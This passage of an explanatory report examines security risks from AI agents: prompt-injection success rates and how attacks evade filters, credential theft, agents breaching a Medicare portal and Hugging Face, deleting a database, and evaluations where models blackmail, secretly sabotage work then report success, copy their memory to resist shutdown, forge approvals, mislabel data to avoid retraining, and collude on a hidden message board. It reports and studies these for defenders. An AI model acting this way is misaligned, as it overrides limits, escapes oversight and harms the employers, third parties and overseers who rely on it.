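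Disguising the instructions mostly made them less effective. The unaltered version succeeded just over 12% of the time, and no disguised version did much better. Base64, an encoding that had worked in older attacks, now mostly failed, and no model followed instructions written in binary. A disguise helps against a filter that screens for suspicious text, but this agent had no filter or other added defence.

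The experiment measures what happens once an agent has opened the hostile page. The researchers sent the agent there directly, whereas a real attacker would also have to get the page into the agent's search results. They tried each attack only once and note that repeated attempts might succeed more often. Many of the models tested are now well over a year old, so their scores shouldn't guide a purchase today.

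Even a score of zero on a fixed list of attacks can't show how a model will respond to an attack written for a particular product. In September 2025 the researcher Abi Raghuram attacked an agent in Notion, a popular program for notes and shared documents. Hidden text in a PDF made the agent read a client list and put the details in a web search request. According to Willison, the agent was running Claude Sonnet 4, which had resisted all 1,068 attacks in the experiment. The Notion agent had different instructions and tools, and Raghuram wrote his attack to suit them.

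### How often injections succeed now

AI developers publish their own injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Journalists and consultants have reported the main 2026 results from these cards. VentureBeat and the digital agency Digital Applied (2026) cover Anthropic's models, while *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic) and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cover OpenAI's.

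| Model and date of results | Type of test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% across 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% on a single attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
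| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Indirect injection | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the developers, because each developer chose its own attacks and settings. The setting can change the result considerably. Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in a restricted coding task, but about one in six attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen. A company therefore needs an attack success rate for the kind of work its own agent does.

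OpenAI's models are much better at resisting attacks from the user than attacks contained in a document. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's standing instructions. Its failure rate for indirect attacks, which come through documents the model reads, was about 75 times higher. GPT-6 Sol failed against only 0.01% of direct attacks, but an employer worried about data theft should look first at the indirect rate, because it covers text that strangers send.

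The rates seem to be falling. GPT-6 Sol's indirect rate is about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, if OpenAI's two tests are comparable. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. The Claude figures in the table describe older models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and newer models may do better still.

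### How a low rate adds up

TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages aren't the odds of a real breach. A thief also needs the agent to read the planted text, have access to something valuable and have a way to send it out, though the thief can try more than once.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that it fails is 0.99, and the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. In general, if *p* is the chance per attempt and *n* is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

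1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, an attacker would have an even chance after 24 attempts.

This formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't change the odds that the next attempt will work. Claude Opus 4.6's results suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong. With a 17.8% success rate on a single attempt, the formula predicts a 79% chance of at least one success within eight attempts and 98% within twenty. VentureBeat reports that the measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts. Attacks probably succeeded almost at once in some test scenarios and almost never in others, a difference the average hides. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, which is still too high to protect valuable data from a persistent attacker.

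The formula can also underestimate the danger because it treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

Attempts against different companies aren't independent, because the same email will often reach agents that run the same model. This doesn't change the average number of successes. If an attacker emails 1,000 companies and each has a 1% chance of losing data, an average of ten companies will lose data per campaign. But if the results are strongly linked, most campaigns might get no data while a few succeed against hundreds of companies.

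### Filters and training against an attacker who adapts

Developers try to protect models from injection with filters and training. A filter inspects the text an agent is about to read, or the action it is about to take, and blocks anything suspicious. During training, developers show the model planted instructions and reward it for ignoring them. OpenAI trains its models on an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text returned by a tool. Rall and colleagues think this training explains why OpenAI's models did so well in their experiment. It may be part of the explanation, but they didn't test the same model with and without the training.

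These defences look much stronger against a fixed list of attacks than against a person who changes the attack after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Those were research defences from 2025, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to today's products. But the comparison shows that a near-zero rate is weak evidence of security if the testers didn't adapt their attacks.

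Filters can also miss harmful text because it looks ordinary. Goel considers filtering cheap and widely useful but notes that attackers may evade it and that malicious input is often hard to distinguish from legitimate input. Willison is harsher about products that advertise 95% detection, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. That rate would be valuable against random accidents, but attackers who find wording that gets through can keep using it.

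Anthropic replied to this kind of criticism in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default in most paid plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. Auto mode lets the software decide which actions can go ahead without the user's approval. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

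Anthropic also compared auto mode with people approving each action. It paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands, though the other 11% would still have got through. This matters because many companies treat human approval as the safe option. Willison, usually a critic of such defences, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

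Zero successes in 720 attempts is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. If the true success rate were 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would still have about a 6% chance of producing no successes. These attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 720 independent ones would. Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that might still work. The instructions for ordinary-looking software could tell the agent to install a second package before running a test, and that package could steal the data. Installing packages is a normal part of programming, so a filter would have to detect that this one was hostile.

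### Stealing the agent's tokens

An attacker who has an agent's token can take data without fooling the model. In August 2025, attackers stole data this way from customers of Drift, a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Drift's owner, Salesloft, let customers connect the assistant to Salesforce, where many companies keep sales records and support cases. Each connection relied on a token that the customer had granted.

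Salesloft later said that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' tokens. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations may have been affected. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August.

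The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other services. Customers sometimes paste these into support requests, so old support records can contain working credentials. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own API tokens in the data taken from its Salesforce account. It replaced them all and reported no sign of misuse.

The attackers didn't have to send Drift's chatbot any messages, so filters, injection training and removing untrusted text wouldn't have prevented these thefts. Salesforce received valid tokens for an application that its customers had approved. Because the attackers stole the tokens from Salesloft, a customer could still lose data even if its own agents were perfectly configured. A thief can use an orphaned agent's token in the same way if nobody has cancelled it.

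Attackers can also use an injection to steal credentials. In November 2025 PromptArmor demonstrated this on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, by putting instructions in tiny type on a web page that posed as a technical guide. According to Willison, Antigravity's default settings stopped the agent from opening the file that held the user's Amazon cloud keys, so the agent read the file through the command line instead. It then sent the keys out through a website on Antigravity's approved list. With those keys, a thief could access the user's cloud account directly, without using the agent again.

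## How do agents leak or destroy data when nobody attacks them?

Antigravity leaked its user's cloud keys because someone had planted instructions on a web page. Agents have also exposed passwords and deleted databases while doing ordinary work for people who meant no harm. An agent may find a file that the company never properly secured, or fetch something for a person who isn't allowed to see it. It may also work around an obstacle in a way nobody expected.

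### Files that were only hard to find

On 1 December 2026, Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, posted a comedy sketch on TikTok in which an employee called Brenda asks Microsoft Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. John's Fortune article about the sketch, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026), explains that the story is fiction.

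In the same article, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that Zenity had seen "many cases" of agents giving employees material information they shouldn't have had. Zenity sells software for policing agents, and Bargury gave no count and named no companies. He also didn't mention layoff plans, so his statement isn't evidence that an assistant has ever told someone about their own dismissal.

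A leak could also happen without any bug. Microsoft says Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view, but in many companies, forgotten shares and old group permissions let people view far more than anyone intended. Microsoft says such oversharing is one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot.

Bargury argues that companies relied on the effort of searching to deter curious people, and that agents don't get tired or frustrated. Agents also find files that an employee had no reason to suspect existed. Office software has had a search box for years, but she would have had to suspect a restructuring before searching for one. Now she can ask an assistant about her goals, and its search for relevant files can turn up a plan to abolish her job. Oversharing therefore now exposes files to the majority of employees, who weren't looking for them.

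A leak like this would be especially awkward in a layoff, because the company couldn't close people's accounts before they heard the news. An employee who learned in December that her job would end in February would have two months of working access, and perhaps a grievance. Correcting every permission takes a long time, but a company planning cuts can start with the few folders that hold the plan. It can also ask Copilot about restructuring from an ordinary employee's account to see what it returns.

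### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

Besides setting permissions, a company can label an email confidential and use data loss prevention rules to stop Copilot from processing it. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails with that label despite such rules. According to John, the error affected emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Microsoft said it had addressed the problem.

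People can normally read their own sent mail, so the error didn't by itself reveal anything to anyone new. But Copilot processed emails that the companies had decided it shouldn't process. An employee could then have pasted a summary into a document that lacked the original's label. During a layoff, a human resources officer's Drafts folder may well contain unsent dismissal letters.

Users had little reason to report the fault, because a summary that the rules should have blocked looks like a permitted one. A company can test for it by labelling a harmless email, asking Copilot to summarise it, and repeating this after software updates.

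### Borrowing the agent's access

Copilot's answers depend on what the user is allowed to see. Some other agents use their own, wider access no matter who is asking, which creates a computer security problem that the programmer Norm Hardy named the "confused deputy" in 1988. Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, that had permission to write to a directory containing billing records. A user told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

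Goel describes a modern version in a hypothetical scenario. A company gives its developers a shared agent that runs on company credentials and can reach proprietary source code and internal services. A developer who can't open a code repository asks the agent about it. The agent's account has access, so the repository returns the code and the agent passes it on to the developer. Neither the agent nor the repository has malfunctioned, and the developer may not know that the code was off limits.

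A human assistant might ask whether the developer was allowed to see the code. The agent could ask too, but it could check the developer's answer only if someone had connected it to the company's permission records.

Goel recommends delegated access instead, using on-behalf-of tokens. With these, the agent can't do anything in the repository that the developer isn't allowed to do. Companies need extra systems to manage the tokens, and narrow permissions can interrupt legitimate work. The tokens also wouldn't help with the layoff file, because the employee already has permission to open it.

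Staff turnover can make a confused deputy more likely. If an agent has its own identity and keeps running after its creator leaves the job, any colleague who can ask it questions can reach whatever the agent can. The danger grows if the agent has inherited permissions from several people who left. If one former employee could see salaries and another could see supplier contracts, anyone who can send the agent a message might obtain both.

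### A missing configuration file

Agents sometimes expose data because a step in their work fails. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables. These are settings that the operating system makes available to programs, and developers often keep passwords and keys in them. The assistant exposed human resources tokens and live passwords for production systems.

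Nobody had to break in, because the assistant could already read the variables. A review might need only one setting, such as the address of a test server, but the assistant collected all the variables.

When an agent reads a password, the password enters its context, which is sent to whichever company runs the model and often saved in a transcript. The employer then has to change the password even if nobody has misused it, because there is no easy way to prove that nobody will.

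The assistant read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions, which fits how agents work. Each session starts with a new context, so an agent warned on Monday won't have that warning on Tuesday unless someone has added it to the agent's memory or standing instructions. An employee who caused the same leak would probably remember the conversation with the security team.

This case is less well documented than some others here. TechRadar tagged the story with the name of NordLayer, a company that sells security software, so the account probably comes from a vendor. The assistant's admission that it had leaked secrets adds little evidence, because a language model can write a convincing confession from whatever is in its context, including a user's accusation. The record of its tool calls is much better evidence.

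Coding agents can also leak passwords through a routine approval feature. Claude Code asks the developer for approval before it runs an unfamiliar command. If the developer chooses "allow always", the program saves the exact command in a hidden file, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Any password in the command is saved too, and becomes public if the developer later publishes the whole project.

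Apiiro, another security vendor, found 1,122 secrets in these files in public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). It found a further 1,160 in older versions of projects, in shared settings files and in transcripts of agents' conversations. These counts don't show how many of the exposed secrets a thief found or used.

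### The Medicare statistics portal

The best-documented case of an agent getting around an obstacle is Australian. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

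OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which Services Australia runs. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent tried different techniques to get the information (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

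The agent had no account or password for the portal, but it had internet access, and the portal had a public page for requesting reports. OpenAI wrote in an email to Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through that page. The model used this to list files, read parts of the portal's internal programs and settings, and create a small test file and read it back.

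The losses seem to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the data were aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Marles also said the system had not been compromised "in any way". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, because a server that runs an outsider's instructions and stores their file has been compromised to some degree.

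The agent was an outsider at Services Australia and an intruder to the people running the portal, although no person had told it to break in. The case is still relevant to insider risk because it shows what an agent may do when a system blocks it, and an agent inside a company can reach many more systems.

This incident is weaker evidence about the agents that companies can buy. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the incident and says it happened during training and evaluation, with an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models.

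*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar case from the same month. An internal OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government's website after the site blocked its first request. The model's written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical, which raises the separate problem of agents that knowingly do harm. By mid-October, OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents in which its models acted without authorisation or failed to follow instructions.

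Consumer agents can take unapproved shortcuts too. In August 2026 an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, commented on an ABC News report of the case and warned that agents may meet a goal through a loophole (ASD, 2026). The harm was tiny, but the user had no reason to complain because they got the booking. A company may likewise hear nothing from an employee whose agent has solved a problem in a way that harms another department.

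### A database and its backups

In the spring of 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude 4.6 deleted a company's production database and its backups. Information Age's *Gone in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed safety rules and deleted the data to resolve a technical error. Deleting something and recreating it is a common way to repair a test system, but on a live system it can wipe out records that customers depend on.

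Nine seconds is too short for anyone to notice and intervene. Even Muneeb Akhter, who was trying to do damage, took longer than that on average to delete each database. Only a safeguard already in place could have helped, such as a second person's approval or a backup that the agent couldn't touch. The company had backups, but the agent had access to them too, so they gave no protection.

The agent later wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Like the coding assistant's confession, this doesn't explain why it acted, but it suggests that the company or the toolmaker had relied on written rules. A rule such as "never delete live data" only adds text to the agent's context, which makes deletion less likely but leaves the agent with permission to delete.

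Replit's agent and Summer Yue's OpenClaw also had instructions that should have stopped them. In all three cases, the limit was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to violate it.

### Why agents look for another way

Training can teach an agent to work around obstacles. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then looked for causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded after doing so. One agent, assigned to recreate a program, exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer, and earned a reward for success.

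A reward makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to it. If the grader checks only the final answer, an agent that breaks in can receive the same score as one that does the work. In the hospital bed case, the grader was another AI model, and it marked some responses correct and others incorrect. An agent trained this way could learn that a refusal is just another technical problem to solve.

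OpenAI says it has since stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation, and has improved its grading and monitoring. Forlini reports these changes but doesn't give any measurement of whether agents now improvise less.

Anthropic found similar behaviour when it investigated security incidents involving its Claude models, and called it recklessness, "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". Claude also tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that mistakes a live system for an exercise may treat breaking into it as part of the exercise.

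Developers can't simply train agents to give up when something fails, because much of an agent's value comes from persistence. If a report has moved to a new folder, most users would like the agent to look for it. The agent can reasonably look in a folder that the user has shared for the task, but it shouldn't read every password on the computer, even though it is technically able to. It should stop and ask if a workaround needs access that nobody meant it to use for that task.

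A company can test this cheaply before it trusts an agent with real data. It can set up a copy of the agent's workspace with fake passwords in it, remove a file the agent needs, and see whether the agent collects the passwords. If it does so even once, the company has a good reason to change the agent's access. A dozen runs without a problem won't prove that the agent is safe.

### Which cases needed an agent?

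People who see agents as an inherited risk would call most of these incidents ordinary configuration faults. One way to test that is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if a conventional program had had the same job and access.

| Case | Would a conventional program have done it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot summarised labelled emails | Yes | A code error can make any program ignore a rule |
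| "Allow always" saved passwords | Yes | The program copied commands into a file, whatever they contained |
| Developer reads forbidden code | Yes | Hardy's compiler misused its wider access in the same way |
| Layoff file appears in an answer | Partly | A search box could find the file, but someone had to look for it |
| Assistant reads every environment variable | Very unlikely | Most programs would report the missing file and stop |
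| Agent deletes a database and its backups | Only if someone had written a delete command | The agent chose deletion as a repair |
| Agent enters the Medicare portal | No, unless someone had built it to attack websites | The agent looked for another way in after a refusal |

The top three rows support the claim, because replacing the agent with older software would have changed nothing important and the fixes are familiar, such as correcting the code or checking the user's own permissions. The "allow always" leak is slightly less clear, because an agent may have written the command with the password in it. But people also type passwords into commands, and a program that saved those commands would leak the passwords too.

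In the last three cases, the agent's discretion turned an ordinary fault into an incident. Passwords were stored where the assistant could read them, one agent could delete both the data and the backups, and a public web page could make a server run instructions. Fixing any one of these faults would have prevented the incident it led to, so fixing configuration is worthwhile.

A company that replaces a conventional program with an agent has to deal with weaknesses it could previously leave alone, including some it hasn't found. A conventional program follows the steps its programmer wrote, so a password stored on the same computer does no harm if none of those steps reads it. An agent may read that password if a file goes missing.

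## Can an agent knowingly act against the organisation it works for?

The agent that deleted a database and its backups was trying to fix a technical error, and nothing suggests that it meant to hurt the company. Researchers have also tested whether agents will do harm when they have good reason to know that the organisation would object. In simulated companies, some models have blackmailed managers or secretly altered their assigned work. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company even though they recognised that the attack was unethical.

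Nobody can directly observe what a model knows, but researchers can look for evidence by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, or by changing one fact about its situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

### The blackmail tests of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for a model harming an organisation to reach a goal or to keep itself running. The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Each model had a harmless business goal, such as a vague instruction to serve American interests. It could also read invented sensitive information and send emails.

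The best-known scenario first appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. The model could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. In another scenario, models could send confidential files to a competitor.

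The study examined two pressures: a threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. The Jerusalem Post reports that misconduct was most likely when one of these was present, and that models frequently disobeyed explicit instructions. All 16 models misbehaved in some way. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, but that is the highest rate for one model under heavy pressure, and it is little help in predicting how an assistant that summarises sales calls would behave.

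### Newer models on the same tests

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero on this evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The company now thinks the main problem was that its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which had not prepared the models to behave well when they could act through tools.

Anthropic first trained a model on examples of good behaviour in situations much like the test, which reduced harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Examples in which the model advises a person facing a dilemma produced the same improvement, even though they were much less like the test. This is encouraging for employers, because a model that has learned only to pass the blackmail test may behave badly in an office unlike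 the test. Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did.

The zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because some of the good behaviour seems to have depended on the model recognising the test. Anthropic withheld the full results of an expanded version of the tests from the Haiku 4.5 system card, which Willison quotes, because the model had often written that it recognised them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers later suppressed the activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that represents awareness of a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

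*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports an outside attempt to repeat two of the scenarios. Every model clearly refused to send files to a competitor, and the researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

### Harder tests in 2026

Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios and tested them on models from six developers. An AI auditor played the agent's coworkers and simulated its tools. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model, and another model classified the results.

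| Scenario | What counted as harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI lab goes ahead with an experiment after the agent has objected to it | The agent secretly changes the work | Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20; ten other models never did |
| A company founder asks the agent to tidy up records of a suspicious payment to himself | The agent alters a record in a way that could hide evidence | From 0 of 20 runs (Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 20 of 20 (DeepSeek V4) |
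| An AI lab publishes a misleading safety result and tells the agent to drop the matter | The agent sends, or tries to send, confidential information outside | Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of 20 runs and six models in 1 of 20 each; six others never did |

In one run of the first scenario, a manager had overruled Gemini 3.1 Pro and restricted where it could post. The agent reasoned that open resistance would fail and wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It changed a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the manager asked about it directly.

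Most models that interfered did so openly. Every model had at least two runs in which it blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. An employer can deal with open interference much more easily than with secret sabotage, but it could still be expensive if, for example, an agent stopped a payroll run because it disagreed with a pay cut.

The founder's scenario mostly tests whether an agent will help a dishonest insider. GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it used the founder's own laptop to warn the lawyer and investors, even though he had told it to stop. The warning may have been well intended, but it was still exfiltration, and an agent that is wrong about a fraud could seriously harm an innocent person.

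In one run of the third scenario, Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The model then gave documents to a hesitant junior employee, told her which outside channels she could use, and helped her word a post for researchers at other companies. Blocking an agent's outbound channels may therefore not be enough if the agent can persuade someone who still has access to one. The table doesn't count this kind of coaching because the study had no reliable automated way to score it.

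Twenty runs are too few to show that a model is safe. A model that leaks in one run out of ten still has about a 12% chance of not leaking in 20 runs.

### Did the models act on purpose?

A model's written reasoning can mislead the people who read it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests, and said they appeared to have believed the targets were simulated. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, but by September the company regretted making such a strong claim on that evidence alone. When it reran parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

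Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues gives better evidence of purpose, because it doesn't depend on the model's explanation. They asked models to read transcripts in which an AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, and to label whether it had complied, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, they told the models that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage such refusals in future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they told it that the "compliant" label would have that effect instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%. For Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

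The transcripts were the same in both versions, so careless reading can't explain the difference. The Claude models seem to have chosen labels for their effect. Models from other developers did this much less, with error rates between 1.1% and 14.4% in the first version, but the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models tend to care about. When the models could decline, most Claude models usually did, but several still gave the wrong label in some runs.

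Showing that an agent acted on purpose is much harder outside a laboratory. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) describes a recent series of claims that Claude silently sabotages people's projects, especially in machine learning. An agent that makes an unrequested change may look like a saboteur when it is only trying to help.

The distrust has a real cause. Anthropic built safeguards into Claude Fable 5 that made it less effective at some AI research without telling the user, and withdrew them after criticism. An agent with safeguards like these works against its user because its maker designed it to, not because it has formed a harmful aim of its own. But an employer that sees only poor work may not be able to tell which of these is the cause.

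### Objections to the simulations

Critics can reasonably call the 2025 scenarios contrived. The researchers had ruled out ethical ways for the models to reach their goals, and a real email assistant would rarely find evidence of an affair alongside a plan to replace it. Lynch and colleagues concede that their newer scenarios aren't real incidents either, and that they deliberately searched for failures. They present the results as early warnings and advise against using the rates to rank models. The objection is weaker for the newer scenarios because the agents could refuse, and many did.

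A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, as Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done, or it might play along with what looks like a story. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show that suspicion caused the sabotage. The researchers chose their main examples from runs where the model voiced no suspicion, but they acknowledge that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

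Anthropic's own explanation gives some support to the idea that the models were acting out a familiar story. The company said it believed the original cause of the blackmail was "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. That may explain the behaviour, but it wouldn't protect an employer, because a confidential file sent to a competitor is leaked whether or not the agent was acting out a story.

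When the 2025 study appeared, nobody knew of a case like this in a real deployment. At least one similar case has occurred since. A maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind, according to Lynch and colleagues. This was real coercion, but its target was an outsider, so it doesn't show an office agent turning on its employer.

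In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. The company says the cases it has found had minimal effects. Its monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview flagged unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses (two per million), according to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. However, an agent may produce hundreds of responses during one task, and monitoring can miss some transfers.

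In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because the security-test incidents had made it less confident about its models overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk is still low for its November models. These ratings cover only catastrophes, so a company can't use them to judge how likely its agent is to leak a customer list.

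### Replacement and layoffs

A threat of replacement was one of the triggers for blackmail, so these agents can be compared with employees who are about to lose their jobs. Both may still have working access when the news reaches them, so it makes sense in both cases to remove the most dangerous access beforehand. An agent that reads company email could come across the plan to retire it.

In one of the 2026 simulations, which involved a shutdown, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran as an OpenClaw agent with instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. Instead, it copied its memory files to a public blog. When the operator told it to remove the copy, it did so but made a secret copy elsewhere. An office agent's memory files might contain customer records. In another simulation, the same model read that a review might reduce its autonomy, then made unauthorised changes, forged a colleague's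 approval and deleted files.

An agent is only partly comparable to a dismissed employee, who loses an income and may resent it for years. The agent starts its next session without resentment unless something in its context or memory prompts it. The experiments also involved threats to replace the AI, not its human colleagues, so they don't show that agents behave worse while a company is laying off people.

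The other trigger, a conflict of goals, may matter more during a reorganisation. DLA Piper says the tests explored what happens when a model's goals conflict with a company's changing direction. For example, a manager might tell an agent to protect sales of a product and then leave, and the new management might decide to drop that product. The agent would still have the old instruction and might read emails about the decision. Nobody has documented a leak that started this way, but a company can reduce the risk by updating an agent's instructions whenever its owner or the business plan changes.

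### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account of the incident. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they note.

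OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over several days, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its involvement on 21 July, it said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions and had gone to Hugging Face to get them. Wijk and colleagues found a somewhat different motive. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

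They had misunderstood the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. One hesitated over harming a real service, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Some refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

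The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Other agents later gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers, so OpenAI, which ran the test, was also a victim. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data, and calls the incident a "warning shot" about what capable agents can do without proper safeguards.

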